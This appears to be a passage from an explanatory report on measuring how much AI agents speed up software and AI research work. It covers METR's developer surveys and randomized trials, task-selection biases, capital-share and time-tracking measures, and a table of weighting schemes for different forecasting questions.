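The result is also surprisingly high. Under METR's assumptions, a fourfold uplift on old tasks would mean at least a fourfold gain in value, but Kwa's and Greenblatt's estimates for Anthropic were far lower, as were the medians for value in METR's broader survey. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower than four, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or possible biases. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they now do with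 AI, which would make their answers closer to uplift on new tasks.

METR instead recommends asking about value directly, as in its own survey. This avoids weighting tasks because respondents make the trade-offs themselves, but their answers can depend heavily on how the questions are worded.

It also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they already have to judge whether AI tools are worth the money. Greenblatt, in a post for Redwood Research, prefers employees who understand the different definitions of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting, even if they don't represent the whole staff. Either group might give better answers than a hurried engineer, but a manager may not know how much of a team's output is added work, and people interested in forecasting may already have a view about how fast AI is progressing. A company could ask both groups the same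 question and publish their answers separately, along with the exact wording and how long people took, two details that Greenblatt found missing from Anthropic's first account of the poll.

Chan and colleagues point out that surveys can also miss automation. If AI takes over a task completely, researchers may stop thinking of it as part of their job and leave it out of their answers. The paper suggests asking, among other things, how AI has changed people's daily tasks, which would at least show that the mix was changing.

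METR has two further ideas that would make answers more reliable. It wants to survey the same people repeatedly and compare their forecasts with what they later report. It also suggests repeating its question about giving up AI tools for a month, but actually taking the tools away from some people, which would give respondents a reason to answer carefully.

### How METR's experiment lost track of both mixes

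METR found that its participants' choice of tasks undermined its experimental results, even though an experiment seems to avoid the problem of inaccurate answers. After its early 2025 trial, METR began a second in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. Developers again listed tasks from their own open-source projects before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

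By then many developers didn't want to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

The remaining tasks matched neither mix because of the random assignment. If a task takes two hours with AI and 20 without, someone with an even chance of either can expect it to take 11 hours. Developers who respond to that expected time will submit the task only if it is worth about 11 hours to them. The threshold would be 20 hours for people without AI and two hours for people with it. METR says in its survey report that developers in both trials plausibly chose tasks based on a time somewhere between the times with and without AI. In the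 second trial, developers also removed the tasks with the largest expected time savings.

| Group in the second trial | Change in time with AI | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers these results very weak evidence and thinks the true savings are probably larger. Other problems arose after the tasks were assigned. Some developers didn't finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some wrote different amounts of documentation or tests depending on whether they had AI, so tasks with the same description could involve different work. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to report how long each task took.

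In February 2026, METR (2026) announced that it was changing the design and listed several options. People might include all their tasks if the experiments were shorter and more intensive, perhaps with higher pay. Giving everyone fixed tasks would prevent them from holding any back, but METR would then have to choose and weight the tasks. If it took them from old tickets, it would be measuring uplift on old tasks.

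METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Both groups could choose their own tasks, so the mix could change naturally, and comparing the value of their output would measure uplift in value. But developers who like AI would be even less willing to risk losing it completely, and METR would need more participants to detect an effect of the same size. Someone would also have to judge the value of very different pieces of work, ideally without knowing who had used AI.

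A developer building a suite can avoid METR's main problem by asking engineers, before anyone knows how the work will be done, to list what they would do if they had agents and what they would do if they didn't. Random samples from the two lists would then represent the new and old mixes, to the extent that engineers can predict their own choices.

### Measures that need no task weights

Some measures track automation without scoring tasks. Chan and colleagues propose software that uses AI to classify what researchers have on their screens and reports how they divide their time. If researchers spent less time writing code and more time directing agents and reviewing their output, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would also show how much time goes to oversight, which historical tickets barely record.

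Time records don't measure how much the agents produce. A researcher who spends two hours a day directing agents could be getting two hours or two weeks of work from them. The software would also miss time spent thinking about a problem on a walk, and wouldn't show whether an hour of review was more tiring than an hour of coding. How employees divide their time can also change because a company changes its priorities. Chan and colleagues consider the method moderately feasible, with employees' privacy as one obstacle.

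Their simplest financial measure is the capital share, the percentage of R&D spending that goes to compute. This share should rise as AI replaces human work. One advantage over human-equivalent hours is that a dashboard built with $20 of inference counts as $20, no matter how many weeks it would have taken to build by hand.

However, most compute spending is unrelated to agents. OpenAI's reported 2024 spending on research compute and salaries gives a capital share of 59%. If the company had doubled its compute budget to run larger experiments, the share would have risen to 74% without any automation. Higher chip prices or wasteful use of compute would also raise it. Cheaper inference would lower it, so the share could fall even as agents did more work.

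Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its compute. A rise in internal inference, especially relative to inference for customers, would be clearer evidence of automation. But more efficient models could do the same work with less compute. Headcount is easy to collect but may not fall until late, because people become more valuable while they are still needed for tasks that agents can't do.

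All of these measures could also miss the most important change. If choosing research directions were the only task still limiting progress, automating it might greatly accelerate AI development but barely change time records or spending. Task scores weighted by hours have the same weakness, since a task that takes few hours can still delay all the others.

### Choosing weights for a particular question

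A developer can calculate several scores from the same tests, each with different weights, if it records the hours each item takes by hand, the hours people would give up for it, the review time and the agent's result. Which score to use depends on what someone wants to know.

| Question | Work to include | Weight for each item |
|---|---|---|
| Could agents have done last year's work? | Finished tickets from last year | Engineer hours spent |
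| Is a new model better than the previous one? | The same fixed suite for both models | Any weights, as long as they stay the same |
| How much more valuable is the team's output? | Everything the team now does | Hours by hand, capped at the hours people would give up |
| How much more could agents take on next year? | Old tickets and a sample of dropped work | The same capped hours, counting failed attempts |
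| Can people keep up with reviewing agents' output? | Everything agents now submit, including rejected work | Hours needed for a proper review |
| How fast could AI speed up its own development? | The list of research tasks that the forecasting model assumes | Labor hours from one base year |
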